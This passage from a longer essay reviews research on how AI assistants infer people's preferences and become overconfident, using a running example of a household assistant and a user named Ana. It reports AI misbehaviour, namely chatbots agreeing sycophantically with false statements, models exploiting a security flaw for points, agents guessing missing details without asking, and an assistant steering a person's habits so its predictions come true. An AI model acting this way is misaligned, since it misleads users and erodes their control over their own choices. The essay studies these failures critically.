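Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent that served as the prior had learned to collect three pieces of food. The agent being modelled, the expert, had learned to reach the lower-left edge. The system watched the expert alongside a decoy that moved at random, and then had to play the expert's game itself. After 35 episodes, its average score over five runs was far better than a random walk's and approached the expert's.

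The result shows that a projected preference can be corrected. The prior agent preferred food and the expert preferred the edge, and the penalties did not stop the system from learning the difference. But the two agents shared a grid, a set of moves and a network design, so the experiment did not test whether projected structure can be corrected. Kuhn and colleagues describe their results as early. They acknowledge that they selected a structurally similar prior agent by hand and have not tested how performance declines as the prior and the other agent diverge. They also have not tried several real agents at once, partial views of the world, or agents whose behaviour changes, and they have not systematically varied the penalty weights.

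They measured the score in the game, which doesn't show whether the system's confidence was justified. Both penalties could cause problems here. Consider a simple version of the entropy penalty, applied to Ana, in which the assistant chooses one probability $q$ for tea by minimizing its average surprise plus the entropy of its own prediction:

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q) + H(q)$$

Without the last term, the best value of $q$ is 0.6, which matches her behaviour, but including the term raises it to 0.82. A system rewarded for confident predictions will report a stronger habit than the person has. This matters more for someone whose evenings vary than for an expert in a gridworld, who has one good move in most positions.

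The penalty on the weights may also be stricter than a real prior. A real prior counts once while the readings keep adding up, so in the kitchen-noise example Ana's readings would eventually outweigh the AI's own value. But programs that train neural networks usually average the error over observations instead of adding it up. With a fixed penalty, the prior then keeps the same share of influence however long the system watches. If the AI in the noise example gave its own value five-sixths of the weight, its estimate would stay at 0.33.

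The distance between two networks' weights is also a poor measure of how much their goals differ. Networks with very different weights can behave identically, and a small change to a few weights can reverse a choice. It is therefore hard to predict which kinds of people such a prior makes difficult to represent.

### Why projection often helps people

People also use themselves as a model for others, and it often helps them. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed estimated that about 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that about 33% would. The researchers interpreted this difference as a bias because both groups thought their own choice was the more common one.

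Dawes (1989), in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect*, objected that one's own choice is evidence about people like oneself, and that even a sample of one is informative to someone with no other data. Suppose a student initially considers every share of agreement from 0 to 100% equally likely. She should then expect two-thirds of the others to agree if she agrees herself, and one-third if she refuses. This gap of 33 percentage points is slightly larger than the 29 that Ross and colleagues found, so a gap between the two groups does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

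Projection becomes a mistake when people keep relying on it after they get better evidence. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people's own answers to personality questions still affected their estimates of how others would answer, even after the researchers explained the bias or gave them feedback on how common each answer was. The effect remained when participants knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. With that much information and the same starting assumption as before, a person's own answer should move the estimate by only about 4 percentage points.

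*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people estimate how others see things by starting from their own view and adjusting it step by step until the answer seems plausible, often stopping too early. In the experiments, people's estimates were more self-centred under time pressure and less so when they were paid to be accurate. An AI may project its own view onto people for other reasons, such as a narrow prior, which more computing time would not widen.

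Computational studies have since found the same pattern in how people learn about particular individuals. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Barnby, Raihani and Dayan (2022) had 697 people predict how a partner would divide money. They described this learning with a Bayesian model whose starting belief about the partner was based on the participant's own preferences. Participants made more accurate predictions about partners who resembled them. Starting from one's own preferences therefore works well for predicting similar people but makes it harder to predict anyone else.

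Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) also make a theoretical case for this approach in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*. They argue that active-inference agents learn from one another most efficiently by assuming that others are "creatures like me" and then tracking how others' information differs from their own. They illustrate this with a simulation of two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells, in which the assumption is true.

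Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) suggest in *A World unto Itself* that evolution has given people a prior belief that their minds are similar to other people's. People communicate partly to gather evidence for this belief, and communicating makes their minds more alike, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. If they are right, the prior stays accurate partly because people keep adapting to each other. The prior is explicitly about members of one's own species, so it gives an AI no reason to expect that people's minds are like its own.

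### How similar do an AI and a person have to be?

The noise example lets us quantify this. Suppose the AI uses the narrow prior (standard deviation 0.1) for many people whose values differ from its own by varying amounts. Its estimates will on average be closer to the truth than estimates from the readings alone, as long as the typical difference (the root mean square) stays below a limit. The table gives this limit and the AI's typical error when the difference is at the limit.

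| Readings per person | Largest typical difference at which projection still helps | Standard deviation the AI states | Typical error at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With a single reading, projection improves the estimate even if people typically differ from the AI by ten times as much as it assumes. This is the strongest argument for simulation, since a household robot meeting a guest for the first time has almost no other information about them. With 20 readings, people have to be about four times closer to the AI for projection to help.

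The last two columns show why accuracy is the wrong test for a system that acts on its confidence. After one reading, projection can be as accurate as leaving out the AI's own model, while the AI's typical error is ten times the error it reports. A designer who checked only whether simulation improved the estimates would approve a system that was still far too confident.

The simulator also has to be similar to the person in the particular process being simulated. Daniel Dennett objected to simulation theory by observing that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind can only draw on what they know about bridges. Heal and Goldman replied that people can simulate one another without a theory because they are relevantly similar, but conceded that simulating a radically different system requires a theory. Heal also limits simulation to rational steps from one thought to another,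 so predicting what a drug will do to someone's mind requires knowledge of the drug.

An AI might reasonably simulate Ana's inference that an empty jar means no coffee, since any competent reasoner would draw it. But it would have to learn how tired she is after a late evening and how caffeine affects that tiredness, because these are facts about her body. An AI trained on human writing may resemble people more closely than one trained in a gridworld, but only tests on people can establish where the resemblance holds.

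Even an AI's skill at planning can mislead it. If it nearly always picks its own best option and assumes Ana does too, it will overestimate her action precision and infer too much from a single uncharacteristic cup.

Dawes's defence also requires that the observer and the others come from the same population. A student's answer is informative about students because she is one of them. An AI's preferences come from its designers and its training, so before treating them as evidence about Ana, someone has to measure how closely the AI's preferences match those of people whose preferences are already known. That measurement would also show how wide the prior should be. It is practical for preferences, because the AI and the people each have a value on the same scale, but it can't be done for a variable the AI lacks, because the AI has no value to compare.

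Human projection also has a safeguard across a society, because people err in different directions and their errors partly cancel. A coffee-lover overestimates how many of her friends want coffee, while a tea-lover overestimates how many want tea. But if a company installs the same AI in a thousand homes, with a narrow prior centered on indifference to noise, every copy will underestimate how much people value quiet in the homes where they care about it.

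## Do today's AI systems misread people with too much confidence?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now guess what people want far more often than any active-inference system does. Developers train them to predict text and then to follow instructions, without giving them a list of candidate goals or setting an action precision. Tests of these models therefore can't confirm or refute the calculations about free-energy minimizers, but they can show whether the predicted errors occur in practice.

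Researchers can detect a wrong attribution by comparing a model's account of a person with what the person wanted or did. To detect overconfidence, they also need to know how sure the model was. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that several signals of confidence are not interchangeable: the probabilities a model gives to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. For example, if an assistant says it is 60% sure that Ana wants tea, then orders tea without asking her, its behaviour suggests more confidence than it stated.

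### Expecting people to be too rational

An observer who overestimates how consistently people pursue their goals infers too much from each choice. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five models of that year, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for a related assumption. The models had to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

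When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, they predicted that people would choose by expected value, the probability-weighted average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value choice, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

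This attribution is wrong in a different way from the exaggerated action precision in Ana's case. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $4 to a 50% chance of $10 may be choosing consistently and simply dislike risk. A model that treats everyone as maximizing expected value gets that person's preferences wrong, whatever it assumes about their consistency.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask the models how sure they were, but their results offer indirect evidence. On a sample of 1,000 problems, the models that reasoned step by step gave the same answer to a problem every time, while people were often divided. GPT-4o's mean squared error against the share of people choosing each gamble was 0.16. The reported correlations and errors imply that a forecaster who said "50%" for every problem would have had an error of about 0.05. The model was better than chance at picking the more popular gamble, but its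 all-or-nothing answers didn't reflect how divided people were. This is partly because the question asked for one person's choice. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the answers followed expected value only slightly less closely.

The models also had to infer people's preferences from their choices. They compared 47 choices among bundles of candies and judged which ones more strongly suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with human observers' ranking at 0.97, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candies. The experiment didn't compare either ranking with what the choosers really wanted. Since people also tend to expect others to be more rational than they really are, the agreement may partly be a shared mistake.

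*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, say two-thirds, wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. In a classic experiment with people, nobody chose 0 and only 6% went below 10. All of the five language models except Llama chose lower numbers than people did in the same settings, as if they expected cleverer opponents.

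The published version of the study included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and reproduced 16 earlier experiments, according to The Daily Star. The researchers' university, HSE University, reports in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* that the models often lost by playing "too smart".

A low guess is only indirect evidence of what a model expects from its opponents, because the model may be repeating the textbook solution, 0. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because the models failed to settle on 0 in the two-player version, where no other number ever does better. They also changed their guesses when the researchers described different opponents, so they weren't treating everyone as equally clever. Alekseenko and colleagues mention another game in which language models were less sophisticated than people. The guessing experiment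 is relevant to whether models misjudge people, but a single guess doesn't show how certain a model was.

### Carrying over the model's own answers

A model might overestimate people's rationality because it has learned a theory that people are rational, or because it works out its own answer and attributes it to everyone. The gambling results fit both explanations. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, close to the 0.94 for its predictions about people.

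In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested for projection more directly. They report that popular language models show the false consensus effect, as people do, and that its strength depends on the prompt. The effect alone doesn't prove faulty reasoning, as Dawes argued about the human studies. It also concerns estimates about people in general, so a model could overestimate how many people in the country drink coffee and still learn from Ana's own words that she wants tea.

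Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. As the models became larger or more advanced, their responses became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs the advanced models often answered rationally. An advanced model that assumed people would answer as it does might therefore predict their preferences fairly well but miss their errors of judgement. This is a conjecture, because the study examined the models' own choices and not whether they project them onto people. Direct tests of whether a model projects its preferences onto the user it is talking to seem to be rare.

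### Stated confidence

Evidence of overconfidence is stronger for factual questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study across a range of tasks, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, adds that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for its outputs.

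*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) comes a little closer to Ana's assistant, because its models recommend items to users. Their average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition, and depended more on the model than on the catalogue. Whether a model was over- or underconfident therefore depended mostly on how accurate it was with a given catalogue. With a catalogue from the review site Yelp, for example, Llama was underconfident, stating about 75% confidence when 87% of its recommendations were real entries.

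Accuracy in that study meant that the recommended item existed, whether or not the user would like it. None of these three studies shows how often a model is right when it claims to be 80% sure of what a user wants. If a model's confidence about what users want were as unresponsive as its confidence about which items exist, an assistant might report 75% confidence both after one evening with Ana and after a hundred, and she couldn't tell from that number whether it was guessing or had good evidence.

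### Guessing instead of asking

A model that guesses at what a request leaves out, without mentioning the gap, behaves as though it were certain. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, most from 2024 or earlier, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models often recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer the questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

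Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity without showing it. That may be too generous, because most of the models were noticeably worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones. Some of their apparent awareness was just a readiness to call a question ambiguous when someone raised the possibility. Answering directly can also be reasonable when one reading is much more likely. The experiment measured behaviour that looks like excess certainty, but not the probability that a model assigned to each reading.

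Agents that act for users show the same tendency. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews a benchmark in which ten models asked for clarification too rarely and did worse as conversations went on. In another benchmark, agents tended to invent missing details that they needed to use a software tool.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, they compared 176 first attempts by three junior researchers with the fuller versions the researchers wrote later. Of the first attempts, 45% lacked limits of scope, such as a time period, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from nearly 900 benchmark questions and gave the versions with and without them to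 three agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4.

The answers to the shortened questions covered less of what the original questions asked for, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. The agents gave well-sourced answers to a somewhat different question. Most often they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing, perhaps because the agents noticed only the most serious gaps.

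A larger share of the agents' search terms appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had already retrieved, so they probably filled in the missing details from what they had learned in training. Their lower scores are evidence of misattribution, and their carrying on without comment is behavioural evidence of overconfidence. But removing people's stated preferences, the detail closest to a goal, lowered scores less than removing scope or terminology, and the drop was often not statistically significant.

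Models do much better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then wrote the software without further help. For two of the nine models, *SWE-Clar* also measured how many tasks the agent completed without asking any questions, and how many it completed when given all the requirements from the start.

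| Coding model | No questions | After questioning the client | All requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These large gains show that current models can ask useful questions and act on the answers. But the instructions explicitly required clarification, so the results don't show that a model would ask without being told to. The simulated client was also unusually good, because it had every requirement and a second program checked its replies before they reached the agent.

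The agents could ask as many questions as they liked and decided for themselves when to stop. Luna stopped when the complete requirements would still have raised its success rate by 26 percentage points. This looks like what one would expect from an agent that uses its own uncertainty to judge whether it knows enough, and so stops exploring too early. Misunderstanding also played some part. In a separate quiz about what the client wanted, the models got 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained wrong. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the quiz and completed 67% of the tasks. The quiz measured wrong attribution, but Li and colleagues did not ask the agents how confident they were in their answers.

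### Would an explicit model of the person do better?

The closest comparison is in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). The task resembles Ana's kitchen, with flights instead of drinks. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to work out how much the user cares about each of these. The researchers compared language models with a program that kept a probability for every possible set of preferences and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They then tested each on new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

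| Recommender | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Explicit Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B did best of the eight language models. Most improved little after the first round, and extending the task to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Ana's assistant infers too much from each evening, whereas these models inferred too little from what the user did. Either error can lead a system to attribute the wrong goal to the user. The test scored only whether the recommendation was correct, so it measured wrong attribution but not overconfidence.

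Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma to imitate either the user's correct choices or the Bayesian program's guesses, which were sensible but sometimes wrong. Imitating the correct choices raised Gemma's final accuracy to 61%, while imitating the guesses raised it to 76%.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found that these versions of Gemma put more probability on the flight they recommended than the Bayesian program did, so the researchers mostly compared them with a version of the program whose softmax was four times as sharp. The Gemma trained on the program's guesses tended to be unsure in the same cases as the program, with a correlation of 0.61 between their uncertainties, compared with 0.30 for the Gemma trained on correct choices. The latter model's internal activity also carried more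 information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

This study comes closer than the others here to measuring overconfidence about what a user wants. But a recommender can reasonably recommend only the best available option even when its prediction that the user will like it is uncertain, so decisive recommendations don't prove that the model's beliefs about the user were too certain.

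The flight task's design also favours the explicit program. Every simulated user belonged to one of 624 types on the program's list, kept the same preferences throughout, and always chose the best flight by those preferences. A traveller who wants the cheapest flight for holidays and the shortest for work is not on the list. As with Ana's working hours, the program would probably become confident in some fixed preference that predicts neither kind of trip well. The program isn't an active-inference model, since it ranks flights by expected utility and doesn't choose its actions to learn more about the user.

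Some recent systems combine the two approaches. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model estimates the probabilities used in an explicit Bayesian calculation about someone's mental state. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model to predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did. Such a system may update its beliefs correctly and still be wrong, because it relies on the language model's assumptions about people. If those assumptions make people too rational, every observed action can add to the error. The flight experiments show that an explicit model of the person can do much better than a language model when its list of possible preferences includes the person's real ones, but they don't show whether it would do better when those preferences are missing.

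## How can a wrong belief about a person create its own evidence?

In the flight experiment, the assistant's recommendations could not change what the simulated user wanted. But an assistant in someone's home can change what the person does, and over time perhaps what they want. If it then treats their behaviour as independent evidence, it can mistake the effects of its own influence for confirmation of a wrong belief.

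Suppose Ana's assistant now makes her a drink each evening. She is usually too busy to make another, so 90% of the time she drinks whatever it sets out, however late she is working. The assistant sets out tea for ten evenings. She drinks it on nine of them and makes herself coffee on the other.

If the assistant treats every cup as a free choice, tea's lead of eight cups puts the odds that Ana prefers tea at 65,536 to 1. An assistant that correctly models its own influence has the same odds after the ten evenings as before, because Ana would take the tea nine times in ten under either goal.

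The false evidence builds up faster than real evidence would. The odds reach a million to one after about 17 evenings with someone who prefers tea, but after only about 13 with Ana, who has no fixed preference.

Chance mostly determines which goal the assistant settles on. Suppose it starts at even odds, tosses a coin to choose the first drink, and from then on serves whichever drink it thinks she prefers. In about 86% of households, it would become certain that she prefers the drink it served first. It would also rarely switch, because once one drink leads by four cups, the chance that the lead ever disappears is about 1 in 6,600.

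### Changing the model or changing the person

An active-inference agent can respond to a wrong prediction by changing its model or by changing the world to fit the prediction. If the prediction is about a person, the agent may influence that person to behave as predicted.

Left to herself, Ana drinks tea on 60% of evenings. An assistant that forecasts tea at 80% has an average surprise of 0.78. If it corrects its forecast to 60%, its surprise falls to 0.67. If it keeps the wrong forecast and sets out tea, she drinks tea on 90% of evenings and its surprise falls to 0.36. Influencing her reduces its surprise by about four times as much as correcting the forecast does.

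A helpful assistant should set out tea for someone who prefers it. The mistake is to count Ana taking the cup as evidence of her preference afterwards. A well-built active-inference agent would avoid this, because its generative model describes how its actions change the world. But its designers have to include the effect of the waiting cup on Ana's choice and get the size of that effect right. Suppose the assistant assumes a coffee-lover would accept the tea only half the time, when she would actually accept it 90% of the time. After the same ten evenings, it would favour "prefers tea" by about 40 to 1.

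A strong hope about someone can also affect how an agent reads and treats them. Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014), in *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, simulated a game of trust in which an agent's preferences about people, such as wanting to deal with fair ones, form part of its prior beliefs. While the agent is unsure of its partner, those beliefs make it more inclined to cooperate. The partner's character cannot change in this model, so the simulation does not show whether the agent's hope makes the partner fairer.

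### Looking, offering and discounting

An assistant can also protect a wrong belief without influencing Ana, by looking only where it expects to find evidence. Suppose it expects her to make tea, so it watches only the tea tin. If she makes tea on 30 evenings and coffee on 20, it records 30 teas and no coffees. If it treats the coffee evenings as missing data, the odds it gives its belief reach about a billion billion to one, compared with a million to one on the full record.

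People also tend to look for evidence that could confirm a hypothesis instead of evidence that could refute it, as the psychologist Peter Wason found in experiments in the early 1960s. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) shows that a form of this habit, called confirmation bias, can be the best strategy for choosing between two hypotheses under particular conditions. In its example, an active-inference agent that maximizes expected information gain would choose the same strategy. Watching only the tin would be harmless if the assistant treated an untouched tin as evidence of coffee.

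Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, simulated confirmation bias in a social network modelled on Twitter, where agents post about two competing ideas and choose whose posts to read. Active inference agents seek observations that they expect to change their beliefs, but they can still be biased because the model they use to form that expectation may be wrong. The researchers gave agents a prior belief that those who agreed with them were better sources of information. The agents formed echo chambers, grew very certain, and then became very difficult to persuade. The simulation is good evidence of what such a prior can do, but it doesn't show that active inference produces the prior, because the researchers built it in.

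A different loop arises when the assistant limits what Ana can do. While the house has coffee, she can still make some on the occasional evening, and each cup counts against the assistant's belief that she wants tea. If the assistant becomes sure enough of that belief to stop buying coffee, this evidence disappears. The odds in favor of tea then keep rising, as they did in the house that only had tea, but this time the assistant has caused the shortage.

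The remaining danger is how the assistant weighs what it sees. A very precise belief takes a long time to correct even under Bayes' rule. If the assistant's odds are a million to one, Ana would have to drink ten more coffees than teas to bring them back to even, though each coffee would still count fully as evidence. The belief becomes much harder to correct if the assistant also uses it to decide which observations to trust, for instance by assuming that a coffee cup probably belonged to a guest.

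Suppose the assistant gives each coffee a fifth of the weight of a tea. After 50 evenings with 20 teas and 30 coffees, it would conclude, at odds of about 270 million to one, that Ana prefers tea, although she had coffee more often. *Science and sanity*, an essay on misinformation, describes how shifts in the weight given to expectations or to outside information can produce fixed beliefs resembling delusions. An assistant that underweights coffees would misread Ana even if it never made her a drink.

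### When the person adapts

In the loops described so far, Ana's tastes don't change. But if she drinks tea every evening for months, she may come to like it more, and the assistant's belief may become true.

Suppose she would at first freely choose tea on 60% of evenings, and each evening of being served tea closes 1% of the remaining gap between that share and 90%. After 100 evenings, she would choose tea 79% of the time, almost exactly what the assistant had predicted all along from its belief that she prefers tea. If the assistant had started with coffee, the same process would have left her choosing coffee 72% of the time. Both assistants would score well on a test of accuracy at the end.

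The rate in this example is invented, but there is evidence that preferences can change in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in psychology and economics and argues that alignment should address how AI systems change people's preferences as well as how well they satisfy them. Some of the studies it cites found that after people choose between options, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as Ana's is. Asking about a preference can also affect it, because people's answers depend on how the question is framed and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options.

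Kanwal and Tran's evidence about AI is less direct. In one study, automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the network. This shows that simple software can change what a group does, but people may have cooperated more because their partners did, without wanting anything different. They also point to music recommendations that turn casual listeners into obsessed fans and to users who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. These are plausible cases of changing preferences, but Kanwal and Tran report no new experiment that separates the AI's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

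They also distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values, which can change separately. Ana might grow to enjoy tea and still need to stay awake to finish her work. An assistant that noticed only her enjoyment would conclude it was serving her well.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The economics paper *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) precisely describes how a wrong belief and a way of acting can support each other. It combines Berk's result about where a wrong model's posterior settles with the game-theoretic idea of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agent's belief fits the data as well as its model allows, and its behaviour is the best given that belief, but the behaviour also determines which data the agent's belief has to fit.

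For a single agent, let $\sigma(x)$ be how often it takes action $x$, let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of consequence $y$ after that action, and let $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The mismatch between a hypothesis and the data is

$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from before, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. The behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$ over the hypotheses such that

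- every action that $\sigma$ uses is optimal for an agent with belief $\mu$, and
- $\mu$ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimize $K(\sigma, \theta)$.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the second condition would require the belief to be correct.

Ana's assistant is in such an equilibrium if it always sets out tea. She then drinks tea 90% of the time, which gives a mismatch of 0.037 for "prefers tea" and 1.146 for "prefers coffee". "Prefers tea" therefore fits best, and an assistant with that belief will set out tea. Always setting out coffee is also an equilibrium, with the belief that she prefers coffee, even though Ana is the same person in both cases. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a similar example, in which a researcher chooses between two wrong accounts of how effort affects the chance of acceptance. In that example, working hard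 only after an encouraging sign is an equilibrium.

When Ana chose her own drinks, the mismatch for "prefers tea" was 0.105. The assistant's influence has cut it by almost two-thirds, so anyone checking the model's fit would see less reason to worry, although the model is just as wrong.

A more flexible model can hide the error completely. Suppose the assistant allows for any share of tea between 0 and 100%, but still ignores the effect of what it sets out. After many evenings of setting out tea, it will settle on 90%, which matches its data perfectly. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent's belief fits everything it observes from its own actions and can be wrong only about actions it has not tried. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) notes that self-confirming equilibria do not always exist, whereas every model of this kind has at least one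 Berk-Nash equilibrium. For example, the assistant that considers only two fixed tastes has no self-confirming equilibrium, since neither taste can account for tea on 90% of evenings.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The reverse does not hold in general, because some equilibria may be unreachable from any reasonable starting belief. The definition therefore identifies where an assistant could get stuck, but not how likely each outcome is. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the definition to settings where one action changes the situation for the next, which would cover an assistant that gradually changes Ana's habits.

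An agent can also believe it has influence that it doesn't have. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticizes a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so a bad one tends to be followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor says. She doesn't account for this, so if she criticizes everything below average and praises everything above it, she will conclude that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by the same amount. She then starts to criticize above-average work too, limited only by the harm to her reputation. Her error persists even though she regularly tries both praise and criticism.

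### An experiment with language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, a chatbot can agree with a false statement or correct it. People reward agreement with probability $p_S$ and correction with probability $p_H$. The chatbot wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to one, so it has a single number, $\theta$, for how often agreement earns a reward, and it takes $1 - \theta$ as the figure for correction. If it agrees on a share $\pi$ of occasions, the best-fitting value is

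$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1 - \pi)(1 - p_H)$$

Suppose a chatbot assumes that people reward agreement with probability $\theta$ and correction with probability $1-\theta$. It agrees when its estimate of $\theta$ is above one half and corrects when it is below. If people actually reward agreement 60% of the time and correction 80% of the time, a chatbot that always agrees estimates $\theta$ at 0.6 and predicts that correction would be rewarded only 40% of the time. Because it never corrects anyone, it gets no evidence that correction is the better choice.

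This is mathematically the same as the case of an assistant that ignores its influence on Ana. Agreeing corresponds to setting out tea, correcting corresponds to setting out coffee, and a reward corresponds to Ana taking the drink. The assistant assumes that her chance of having tea is $\theta$ whichever drink it sets out. There are four possibilities, excluding cases where a probability is exactly one half.

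| Agreement rewarded | Correction rewarded | Chatbot in the long run | The same case with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the time | Under half | Always agrees | She mostly has tea whatever is waiting, and the assistant settles on tea |
| Under half | Over half | Always corrects | She mostly has coffee whatever is waiting, and the assistant settles on coffee |
| Over half | Over half | Either, depending on how it starts | She mostly takes what is waiting, and the assistant settles on either drink |
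| Under half | Under half | Keeps switching | She mostly takes the other drink, and the assistant never settles |

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each round, a simulated user made a false statement, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to agree with the user or correct them. It then received a score of 0 or 1. Its instructions were to maximize "user satisfaction" and to learn from the ten most recent rounds. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two reward probabilities, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each, and analyzed the last ten rounds of each run.

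The results matched the table. The median rate of agreement was near zero when only correction succeeded more than half the time, and close to total when only agreement did. Results varied widely when both usually succeeded, and the models switched most often when both usually failed.

Xu and colleagues say that this definitively rules out standard equilibrium models, but they compare the models with an agent that already knows both reward probabilities. A more ordinary learner could produce much the same pattern. Suppose it estimates the two rewards separately, uses only the last ten rounds, and never explores. If its first choice is usually rewarded, it will stick with that choice and not discover that the other is better. If both choices usually fail, it will leave one, fail with the other too, and return once the earlier failures have dropped out of its memory. The experiment didn't measure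 whether the models treated the two probabilities as adding up to one.

A second experiment made the beliefs explicit. Each model repeatedly chose between reporting a security flaw, for a sure 10 points, and exploiting it, for 100 points if undetected and −100 if detected. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of detection is below 45%. Models with an "overconfident" prompt exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while models with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third group had to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. They exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but often still exploited it when the risk was above 45%.

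Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's built-in beliefs determine whether it is safe, whatever the real risks. But the overconfident prompt instructed the models to put the risk below 10% and to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". Their behaviour shows that they followed instructions, but it is little evidence of whether a model would ignore its failures without being told to. The third group's results are also weak support, because the theory allows both actions to persist above 45%, so almost any rate would have been consistent with it.

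The proposed remedy is to build systems that cannot represent beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This might be reasonable for a few actions that are never acceptable, but using it as a general approach to understanding people would leave even more true explanations out of the model.

### When does the loop break?

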